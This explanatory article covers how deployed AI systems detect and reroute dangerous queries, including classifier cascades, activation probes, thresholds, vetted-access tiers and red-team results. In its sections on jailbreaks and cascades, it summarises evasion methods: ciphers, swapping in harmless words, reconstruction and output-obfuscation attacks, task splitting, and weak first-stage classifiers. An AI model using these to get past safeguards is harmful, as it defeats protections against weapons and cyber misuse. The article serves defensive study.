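# Targeted per-query safety interventions in deployed AI systems

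## What it means to intervene on single queries

A per-query intervention is a safety measure that an AI system applies to a single request, exchange or conversation because an automated check has flagged it as dangerous. The system handles all other traffic as usual. Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as Claude or ChatGPT, use these interventions mainly against misuse, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen more dangerous. Depending on the system, it may refuse a flagged request, send it to a weaker model, or answer it with a model that the operator has altered for that request.

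### Measures that change every answer

Most safety work on language models changes the system for everybody, rather than intervening on single queries. Safety training is the most familiar example. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, its developer trains it further to behave as the developer wants, which includes declining dangerous requests. This changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Since every answer comes from the same weights, any answer may shift a little.

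A lighter tool is a fixed system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator puts in front of every conversation. A user who asks about a tax return gets the same prompt as a user in distress. In its *System Card* (2026) for a June 2026 model, Anthropic reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. The company says that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, largely dealt with the problem while it worked on a fix in training.

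Developers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Unlike the weights, activations differ with every input. Adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the activations pushes the model's behaviour one way, but a vector applied to every request can also damage ordinary answers.

A developer can also withhold a model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave it only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, about 150 organizations according to TechSpot. No one else could use it, even for the great majority of purposes that have nothing to do with hacking.

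A developer can also hold back one ability in training and release the rest. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with its November 2026 models, limiting their gains in certain research skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. The company says related abilities, such as writing code as an autonomous agent, did not suffer. If that is right, a model-wide measure can have fairly narrow effects. It still leaves the company with no full version to give a researcher who has a good reason to want one.

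Safety training also teaches a model to refuse some requests and answer others, but a separate layer gives the developer a score to inspect and a setting to adjust. A trained model has neither, because the same weights determine both whether it answers and what it writes. If it refuses too many chemistry questions, the developer has to train it further, which may disrupt other behavior.

### One model, two products

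On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a single model as two products. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners, at first the members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had shared Mythos Preview. The two products have the same weights and, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, the same price, but different safeguards. Fable 5 runs with automated checks for requests in a few dangerous fields, chiefly cybersecurity and biology. When a check flags a request, the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the Glasswing partners so that they could use the model's full capabilities for defensive work.

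Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, again describes one underlying model under two names, and organizations can now apply for the Mythos version through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The pair is unusually convenient for studying per-query interventions. Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, the gap between what Mythos 5 can do with its safeguards off and what the public can get out of Fable 5 comes from the per-query layer.

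### A detector, a threshold and an action

Every per-query intervention has three parts: a detector that scores each query by how dangerous it looks, a threshold, and an action the system takes on any query that scores above the threshold.

The detector is usually a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, here "harmful" and "harmless". It is normally smaller than the model it guards and needs less computation. An early design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. For cybersecurity, Fable 5 instead screens all traffic with an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations. Traffic flagged as suspicious goes to a separate language model, which contributes to the final verdict. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes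 such a cascade and reports that it needs a fortieth of the computation of the paper's baseline, a single large classifier that judges input and output together.

"Query" is a loose word for what these detectors judge. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns customers that text they never typed can set off the checks on Fable 5, which cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A dangerous task also doesn't always look dangerous at the start. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity safeguards on ExploitBench, a test in which a model must build working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, by which time the model had done a good deal of work.

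Someone has to choose the threshold, because no detector separates harmful requests from harmless ones cleanly. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably innocent requests that the company blocks on purpose, and explains that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A better detector can also catch more harmful requests, without blocking more harmless ones. In practice, developers tend to make both changes together, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed to an improvement.

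The safety margin also has to allow for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model or its safeguards fail, for example by disguising a forbidden request. Most jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, because these work on most harmful requests in a field. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that the technique had only reached into the safety margin, since much weaker models could do the same things. Even so, Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic conceded that the classifier also flagged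 harmless requests more often in routine coding.

Fable 5 mostly relies on fallback, in which a different and usually less capable model answers the flagged query. This is the default in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who use the model through its API get a block and a stated reason, unless they have set up a fallback themselves. More invasive actions are possible. Willison (2026) quoted on his blog a passage from the first version of the system card, soon withdrawn, in which Anthropic planned to weaken some answers by rewriting the prompt, using steering vectors or applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small trained component to the weights.

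An operator can replace any of the three parts without changing the model. Anthropic did so twice in the first two months, with the July classifier and with a retrained biology classifier in August. By then, flagged biology requests were going to a newer fallback model, Opus 5.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose that a system receives 1,000 queries, 20 of them harmful, and that its detector flags 67. The numbers are invented.

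| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The 18 harmful queries that the detector flagged are true positives, and the 49 harmless ones are false positives. The 2 harmful queries that slipped through are false negatives. From these counts come the rates that people use to describe such a system:

- The base rate is the share of all queries that are harmful, 20 in 1,000 or 2%.
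- The true-positive rate is the share of harmful queries that the detector flags, 18 of 20 or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it flags, 49 of 980 or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged queries that are harmful, 18 of 67 or about 27%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly, 67 in 1,000 or 6.7%.

A detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. This one flags only one in twenty harmless queries, yet almost three quarters of the queries it flags are harmless, because harmless queries are much more common than harmful ones.

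Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. If the system refuses everything it flags, the table contains 49 over-refusals. If it instead hands flagged queries to a weaker model that answers them, there may be no over-refusals, but 49 people still get a worse answer than they could have had. A system can therefore have a low over-refusal rate and a high false-positive rate.

An operator can measure only the flag rate directly from its traffic. Measuring the other rates requires someone to determine which queries were actually harmful, and users with bad intentions do not disclose them. For this reason, published figures are often flag rates. Perez and Sharma give a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, and Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Neither figure measures the share of mistakes. The two figures are also not comparable,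 since a session may contain dozens of queries and is counted if even one is flagged.

### What the approach offers

Intervening on single queries lets most users keep the full model. In Anthropic's early data, Fable 5 did not fall back at all in more than 95% of sessions, and the company describes its performance in those sessions as effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many of these blocks would be mistakes, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have kept the model from everyone for weeks or months. If the safeguards hold, this arrangement is clearly better for a programmer or a financial analyst than the one offered in April. Whether it is better overall depends on whom the system flags, how often it flags them wrongly,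 and what it then does with them.

The 5% of sessions in which the classifiers fired were concentrated among certain users, so an average over all sessions hides how much those users were affected. A biologist who used Fable 5 in June more or less got Opus 4.8 for her professional questions. Anthropic draws the same conclusion about security work, where it found Fable 5's performance "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8 because the classifiers fired so consistently.

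Wrongful flags appear to have declined since launch. Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then promised users of Claude Code, its programming tool, around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, and Help Net Security relays a further drop of about 55% in all blocks with Fable 5.2. But fewer flags can mean that the detector makes fewer mistakes, that the operator has raised the threshold, or that the operator now permits something it used to block. Part of the September drop came from this last kind of change, since Fable 5.1 was the first version that users could use to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on its predecessor, but flag counts can't confirm this because they don't measure how many harmful queries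 get through.

What happens after a query is flagged matters to both harmless users and attackers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) slightly overstates the limits of the fallback model when it explains the fallback by saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. In a test where the models had to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, or 22 trials. Passing a request to the weaker model therefore removes most of that ability, and Opus 4.8's own safeguards have to deal with the rest.

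## Deciding which queries to target

The developer has to define what a detector should flag. The worry that someone might use the model to build a biological weapon doesn't settle whether the system should flag a student's question about how viruses enter cells. The developer has to work out who might do the harm, what they would need from the model, and which requests to treat as attempts to get it.

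### From a worry to a definition

Anthropic (2026) uses two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, the model gives people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help in making and using a known kind of weapon. In CB-2, the model helps a well-resourced team develop a new kind of weapon by taking the place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

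CB-1 is much easier to turn into a definition. Experts know which weapons exist and roughly what making them involves, so a developer can write down the kinds of help to withhold. Anthropic's older blocking classifiers, which run on all its recent frontier models, work roughly like this. Anthropic describes their target as a "narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries" in its launch announcement for Fable 5.

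Nobody can write such a list for weapons that don't exist yet. A team trying to develop one would mostly ask the same questions as other biologists. Anthropic gives the example of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. It asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics. The Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and their request might look the same as a gene therapist's.

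Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but with much less confidence than for earlier models. The strongest piece of evidence against this conclusion was an exercise in which six two-person teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, though six teams are too few to prove much. Anthropic still restricted frontier biology research on Fable 5, so a serious doubt was enough for it to target a field.

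### Targeting an act or a topic

The older classifiers detect harmful acts, such as getting help with a known weapon, while those Anthropic added for Fable 5 detect topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model) and frontier AI development. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, regardless of the user's purpose. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically broad".

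Anthropic goes this far because so much advanced work is dual-use, meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own network, asks for much the same things as a criminal attacking someone else's. A detector that looks for harmful acts has to tell them apart by what they write, and the criminal can write what the tester would write. He would have more trouble evading a detector that looks for the topic, regardless of which of them is asking. He would have to hide what the request is about, even though any answer that helps him will be about the same thing.

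Targeting a topic takes the full model away from everyone who works in the field, including testers. If a developer targets acts instead, the people harmed are mainly the victims of whatever gets through. Topics are also quicker to cover, which suited Anthropic because it wanted to launch early.

Frontier model development is an unusual case because Anthropic wants to keep its model away from the topic itself. The company worries about speeding up other developers, possibly including well-meaning ones, who build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but they don't deter the people most willing to break them. The classifier, which at first acted without telling the user, doesn't need to judge intent. It targets a few specialized kinds of work, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that run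 a model's initial training. A targeted topic can be narrow, and Anthropic expects this classifier to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers cover only part of the field. Anthropic describes their target as potentially harmful offensive work, including work that could serve either attack or defence. This is broader than a list of forbidden acts. ALICE, an outside firm that tested very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, found that they blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently.

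In September Anthropic changed its rule for Fable 5.1 to block work whose skills are more useful to attackers than to defenders. It now lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of software that programmers write, since this mostly helps defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form that computers run, because attackers often have no access to the source code. Anthropic admits that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary, but it blocks them too. The new rule still depends on the kind of work rather than the user's intentions, but a detector can often identify from the request itself whether the work involves source code or a binary.

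These classifiers cover only a small part of the ways people might misuse a model. Anthropic mostly uses them in fields where the model could give a malicious user serious help that a search engine couldn't. It also tested harmful requests in 16 areas of its usage policy and in seven languages. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of these requests with its classifiers running, and Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% without deployment safeguards, a difference within the margin of error. For most kinds of misuse, then, the company still relies on the model's training and the system prompt.

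### Turning written rules into training examples

Training a classifier takes many labelled examples, not just a definition, and real requests for help with weapons are rare. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic researchers therefore had a language model write the examples.

The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content that the system should allow and forbid. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each entry, and the entry determined their label. The researchers then had models translate and rephrase the examples and add known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier would be trained on the same content in many forms. When the rules change, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

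The allowed entries matter as much as the forbidden ones. If every example that mentions a toxin is harmful, the classifier may learn to flag the word, so it also needs harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how hospitals treat poisoning. If the rules leave a case unclear, the examples the model writes will in effect settle how the classifier treats it, and the developer may not notice until users complain.

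Anthropic says it modelled Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers on this work, but that it started instead from a collection of exchanges that broke its rules. It adapted these to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers, programs that search for ways past the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible.

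Developers can also use written rules to label real traffic. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model apply Anthropic's policy to decide which were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. A test like this can reveal where a classifier departs from the policy but not where the policy itself is mistaken, because the grader follows the same policy.

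### What counts as one query

The developer also has to decide how much text the detector should judge at once. The smallest unit is a single message, which the system can check before the model starts to answer. But a message such as "now do the next step" means little by itself. Judging the message together with the model's answer helps when a vague question leads to a dangerous answer.

In Fable 5, the final cybersecurity verdict applies to a whole conversation. 10a Labs, another outside firm, spent about 20 hours trying to get the safeguarded model to create ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but failed. According to Anthropic, the testers found that the classifiers detected risky keywords and also the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together.

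Long tasks give a detector more evidence. Within a few hours, red-teamers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps in a row as an agent, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute warned against using these times to measure the strength of the safeguards, since it was still adapting its methods. The drawback of waiting for more evidence is that the model keeps working in the meantime, as it did in the ExploitBench test.

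Some misuse is visible only across many requests, from one account or several. In distillation, each request may be an ordinary question, and the quantity and pattern of requests reveal the misuse. This is one reason Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of most business customers. It promises not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it. Customers still give up some privacy, and this monitoring often detects misuse only after the model has answered.

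### Harm assembled from harmless requests

The main limit of judging queries one at a time is that a person can split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Anthropic tested its models on this in long conversations with a user simulated by another Claude model, which followed instructions from the company's policy experts. In one conversation, the user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one by one, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests, citing what the earlier ones had already put together. In tests on violent extremism, it kept taking earlier turns into account after the user tried to "start fresh". The reviewers considered this the clearest strength they found across subjects.

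However, Mythos 5 had no deployment safeguards in these tests, so it had learned in training to consider the requests together rather than relying on a detector. The finding also rests on Anthropic's own staff reading transcripts, and it covers only requests within a single conversation. A user could open a new conversation for each request, or take some to another company's model.

Even within one conversation, the full context may emerge too late to guide the model's early answers. The reviewers noticed that Mythos 5 sometimes gave more technical detail than necessary at the start, before the user's purpose was clear. In their example, the material was easy to find elsewhere, and the model later withheld the operational specifics.

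Tests made only of single messages can miss such problems. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 99.34% of single risky messages about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 58% of longer conversations on these topics, give or take 14 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one bad reply makes a whole conversation count as a failure. With the claude.ai system prompt, the conversation score rose to 96%.

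Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training, provides more direct evidence about detectors. It has up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a short hacking task, and it can break the task into smaller pieces or go back and try again whenever the safeguards block it. Anthropic reports that it completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Broad targeting probably helps, because a small piece of an attack can still look like offensive security work even though it may no longer look like an attack. The comparison can't isolate this effect, since the safeguards may differ in other ways too.

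The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws, sending over 6,500 requests. According to Anthropic, the firm never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, and in ten of them the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that the policy permits, such as requests for fixes and tests to verify them. A more accurate detector wouldn't have stopped these ten, because each request was allowed. Anthropic would have to either judge related requests together or forbid more requests, and the second option would block some of the defensive work it had just decided to allow.

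### Exemptions for vetted users

If a developer can't tell from the text of a request whether the user is a penetration tester or a criminal, it can check who the user is and lift some safeguards for people it trusts. Such exemptions make broad targeting easier to defend because they can spare some of the legitimate users it would hurt most.

Anthropic grants exemptions field by field. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. For selected life scientists, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so a biologist vetted for gene therapy would not also get help with hacking.

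For security work, the company runs an application scheme that at first covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the blocked work in two. No approval through the scheme could unlock "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware. Approved users could do "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities for a defensive purpose. In October the scheme expanded to Mythos models, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers:

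| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

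Anthropic vets members and, in return, relaxes some of the checks on their queries. Individuals verify their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. In-house red teams must supply further proof, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic still forbids some activities in all three tiers, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. By default, it also retains members' data to look for misuse.

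Honest applicants can still be rejected. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic says that it considers whether someone could compel an organization to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. In the summer, it had said that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Approved users may also be blocked from doing work that their tier allows.

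OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It later gained further tiers and now has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI says approved Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while another model, Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for anyone without Red access. API developers must also select the exemption in the request, so a company can limit it to the work that needs it. Even then, OpenAI's systems may block, slow or reroute a request that looks high-risk, and the model may still refuse.

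An exemption also makes an account worth stealing. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to have a physical security key, in addition to the government ID check described in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires organizations to replace the keys their software uses to access the model at least every seven days. Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI had to withdraw access from some individual Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process, and asked those users to apply again.

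Developers can also let more people benefit from a restricted model by limiting what they can get out of it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model and can try to steer it. Anthropic's Claude Security product instead runs a Mythos-class model over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without letting the customer prompt the model. An attacker could also use a list of unfixed flaws, so the safety of this arrangement depends heavily on customers scanning only code that they own. It also works only for tasks that Anthropic or its partners have built a product for, so a researcher with an unusual question still has to apply for access.

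## Detecting the targeted queries

Once a developer has decided what to target, it needs a detector that is fast enough and uses little enough compute to run on every query. The best-documented design is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They changed their older system in several steps and attacked the result after each major change, so outsiders can see roughly what each change contributed.

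### The first generation

The input and output classifiers of the 2025 system were language models that the researchers had trained further for this job. The output classifier read only the answer, while the main model was still writing it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed the threshold, the system cut the answer off. Judging finished answers would have been easier, but chat services show text as the model produces it and can't take back what the user has already read.

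Perez, Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but none got all ten answers with one jailbreak. One report looked like a success, but it exploited a bug that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which is far too much for a real product.

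The figures usually quoted for the first generation, a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points and 23.7% more computation, come from a version built after the prototype. It had smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a longer list of permitted content, and it guarded only against chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader list of forbidden weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. In tests with automatically generated jailbreaks instead of human attackers, the chemical-weapons version blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 0.38-point rise is uncertain because it amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Perez, Sharma and colleagues noted that it was not statistically significant.

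In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Some of the best attacks used ciphers, or replaced the name of a nerve agent with a harmless word such as "water". Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic did not change during the week.

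### Judging both sides together

Replacing a chemical's name with "water" works because the output classifier never reads the message that sets up the substitution. In further tests, Perez, Sharma and colleagues found two types of attack that exploit this kind of gap. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a forbidden question across harmless text, for example as fragments inside a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. The input classifier then reads what looks like ordinary code. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings", so the output classifier reads text that resembles cooking advice.

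Disguising a query makes the model's answers worse, which provides some protection. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right in normal use but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The researchers were worried by the difference between the two attacks because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that degrades the answers less.

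The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first checks the user's message alone, then checks the message and answer together after each batch of tokens the main model writes. If the message sets up a code, the classifier has the information it needs to decode the answer. The answer also often reveals a question hidden in the message, because the main model has to put the pieces back together. The researchers did no special training for this and ran their input classifier on whole exchanges.

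The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair because it used a larger model to check outputs. To see whether it was safer, the researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning jailbreaks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half as much detail as it would without safeguards. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half as many per query.

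These numbers are too small to be conclusive. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding only two could easily be luck. The time attackers needed also suggests an improvement. Under the old design, four jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

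### Screening cheaply and checking the rest

Very little traffic has anything to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to run a large classifier on all of it. In a cascade, a cheap first stage screens everything and escalates only suspicious exchanges to an expensive second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of such a system:

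cost per query = first-stage cost + (escalated share × second-stage cost)

Perez, Sharma and colleagues first built a cascade of two language models. The first model cost about a third as much to run as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per query, the whole cascade costs 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units per query. The first stage accounts for 77% of this cost because it runs on every query. Halving the escalated share would save only about 12%, while halving the cost of the first stage would save almost 40%.

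The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from the newer model and software in the second stage, which needed three times less computation even without a first stage.

When the first stage wrongly flags a harmless query, the system uses a little more computation but doesn't refuse it. The operator can therefore set the first threshold very low. OpenAI's systems use a particularly broad first stage, which only determines whether a text is about a high-risk topic such as biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts directly.

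Missed attacks are a more serious problem, because the second stage never receives them. The true-positive rate of the whole system is a product:

system's true-positive rate = first-stage true-positive rate × share of the escalated harmful queries that the second stage flags

The last factor can't be greater than 1, so the system can never catch a larger share of harmful queries than its first stage does. Suppose the first stage passes 2 of 20 harmful queries as harmless. Even a perfect second stage can then flag only 18, or 90%. If it flags 95% of the harmful queries it receives, the system catches 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this reliance on the first stage could help attackers, since a request that the weak classifier passes as harmless never reaches the strong one.

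The same multiplication keeps false alarms down, because the system refuses a harmless query only if both stages flag it. On a fixed test set, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strong classifier alone. They think this happened because the two classifiers made different mistakes, so the first stage removed many more false alarms than real attacks. The advantage might disappear against attackers who look for weaknesses in the first stage.

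Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the language-model cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of these jailbreaks drew answers to all eight questions. But Perez, Sharma and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

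### Reading the model's own activations

Since the first stage accounted for most of the computation, the researchers looked for one that needed less, and used a linear activation probe. The main model already computes the activations, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic. In the researchers' example, which uses Google's Gemma models, a probe on every layer of the model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. Using the model with 4 billion weights as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

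The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b. The sum zₜ is called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher estimated probability of harm. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2 gives about 88%, and −4 gives about 2%.

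A single token can produce a high score by accident. During training, the researchers therefore replaced each logit with the average of the last 16:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the last 16 logits means that one alarming word has little effect unless the surrounding words also look harmful. In use, an exponential moving average replaces this calculation. It blends each new logit with the running average, so the system has to store only one number instead of 16.

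The training labels posed another problem because each label applied to a whole exchange, but the probe had to score every token. For example, two conversations might open with the same question about cleaning products before one turns to chemical weapons. The label marks that whole conversation as harmful, including its innocent opening. Under ordinary training, the probe would learn to give the opening a 50% probability of harm, because half of the examples with that opening are labeled harmful.

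The researchers solved this by giving some tokens more influence on training than others:

loss = Σₜ weightₜ × errorₜ

weightₜ = e^(sₜ/τ) / Σᵤ e^(sᵤ/τ)

Training tries to reduce the loss. Both sums run over the tokens of the exchange. The error is the standard binary cross-entropy, which grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. The constant τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. With τ = 1, the value the researchers chose, a token with a smoothed logit of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with −4.

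The probe is barely penalized for scoring the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as harmless if it gives a high score once the harmful part begins. But a single confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets nearly all the weight and makes the loss very large. This matches deployment, where one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

The researchers tested probes for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work wasn't used in training. They set each detector to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the cascade's first-stage language model and almost as few as its larger second-stage one. It did worse without smoothing or without weighting, and worst without both. It also did worse when it used only some of the model's layers.

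However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This is an unfortunate weakness because scientists already bear much of the burden of broad targeting. The test also reused a fixed set of old attacks, so nobody was trying to get past the probe itself.

Researchers disagree about how well probes would withstand such an attempt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are harder to fool, because changing a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking it into a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues caution that probes may be more vulnerable to direct attack than separate classifiers, partly because they are built into the model under attack. Earlier research has shown that attacks can defeat linear probes, although these attacks often require access to the model's internals, which customers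 of a commercial service don't have.

### Combining the probe and the classifier

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe runs on every exchange while the model writes, and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system doesn't discard the probe's score at this point, but combines it with the classifier's:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

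If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final logit is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score.

Combining two detectors in this way, called an ensemble, helps most when they make different mistakes. Perez, Sharma and colleagues found that the probe's ranking of the same attacks matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than another separate classifier's ranking did. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also missed fewer attacks than the two separate classifiers together, and used less compute. The researchers picked the best weights for each combination using the same attacks they reported results on, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. This probably didn't matter much for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

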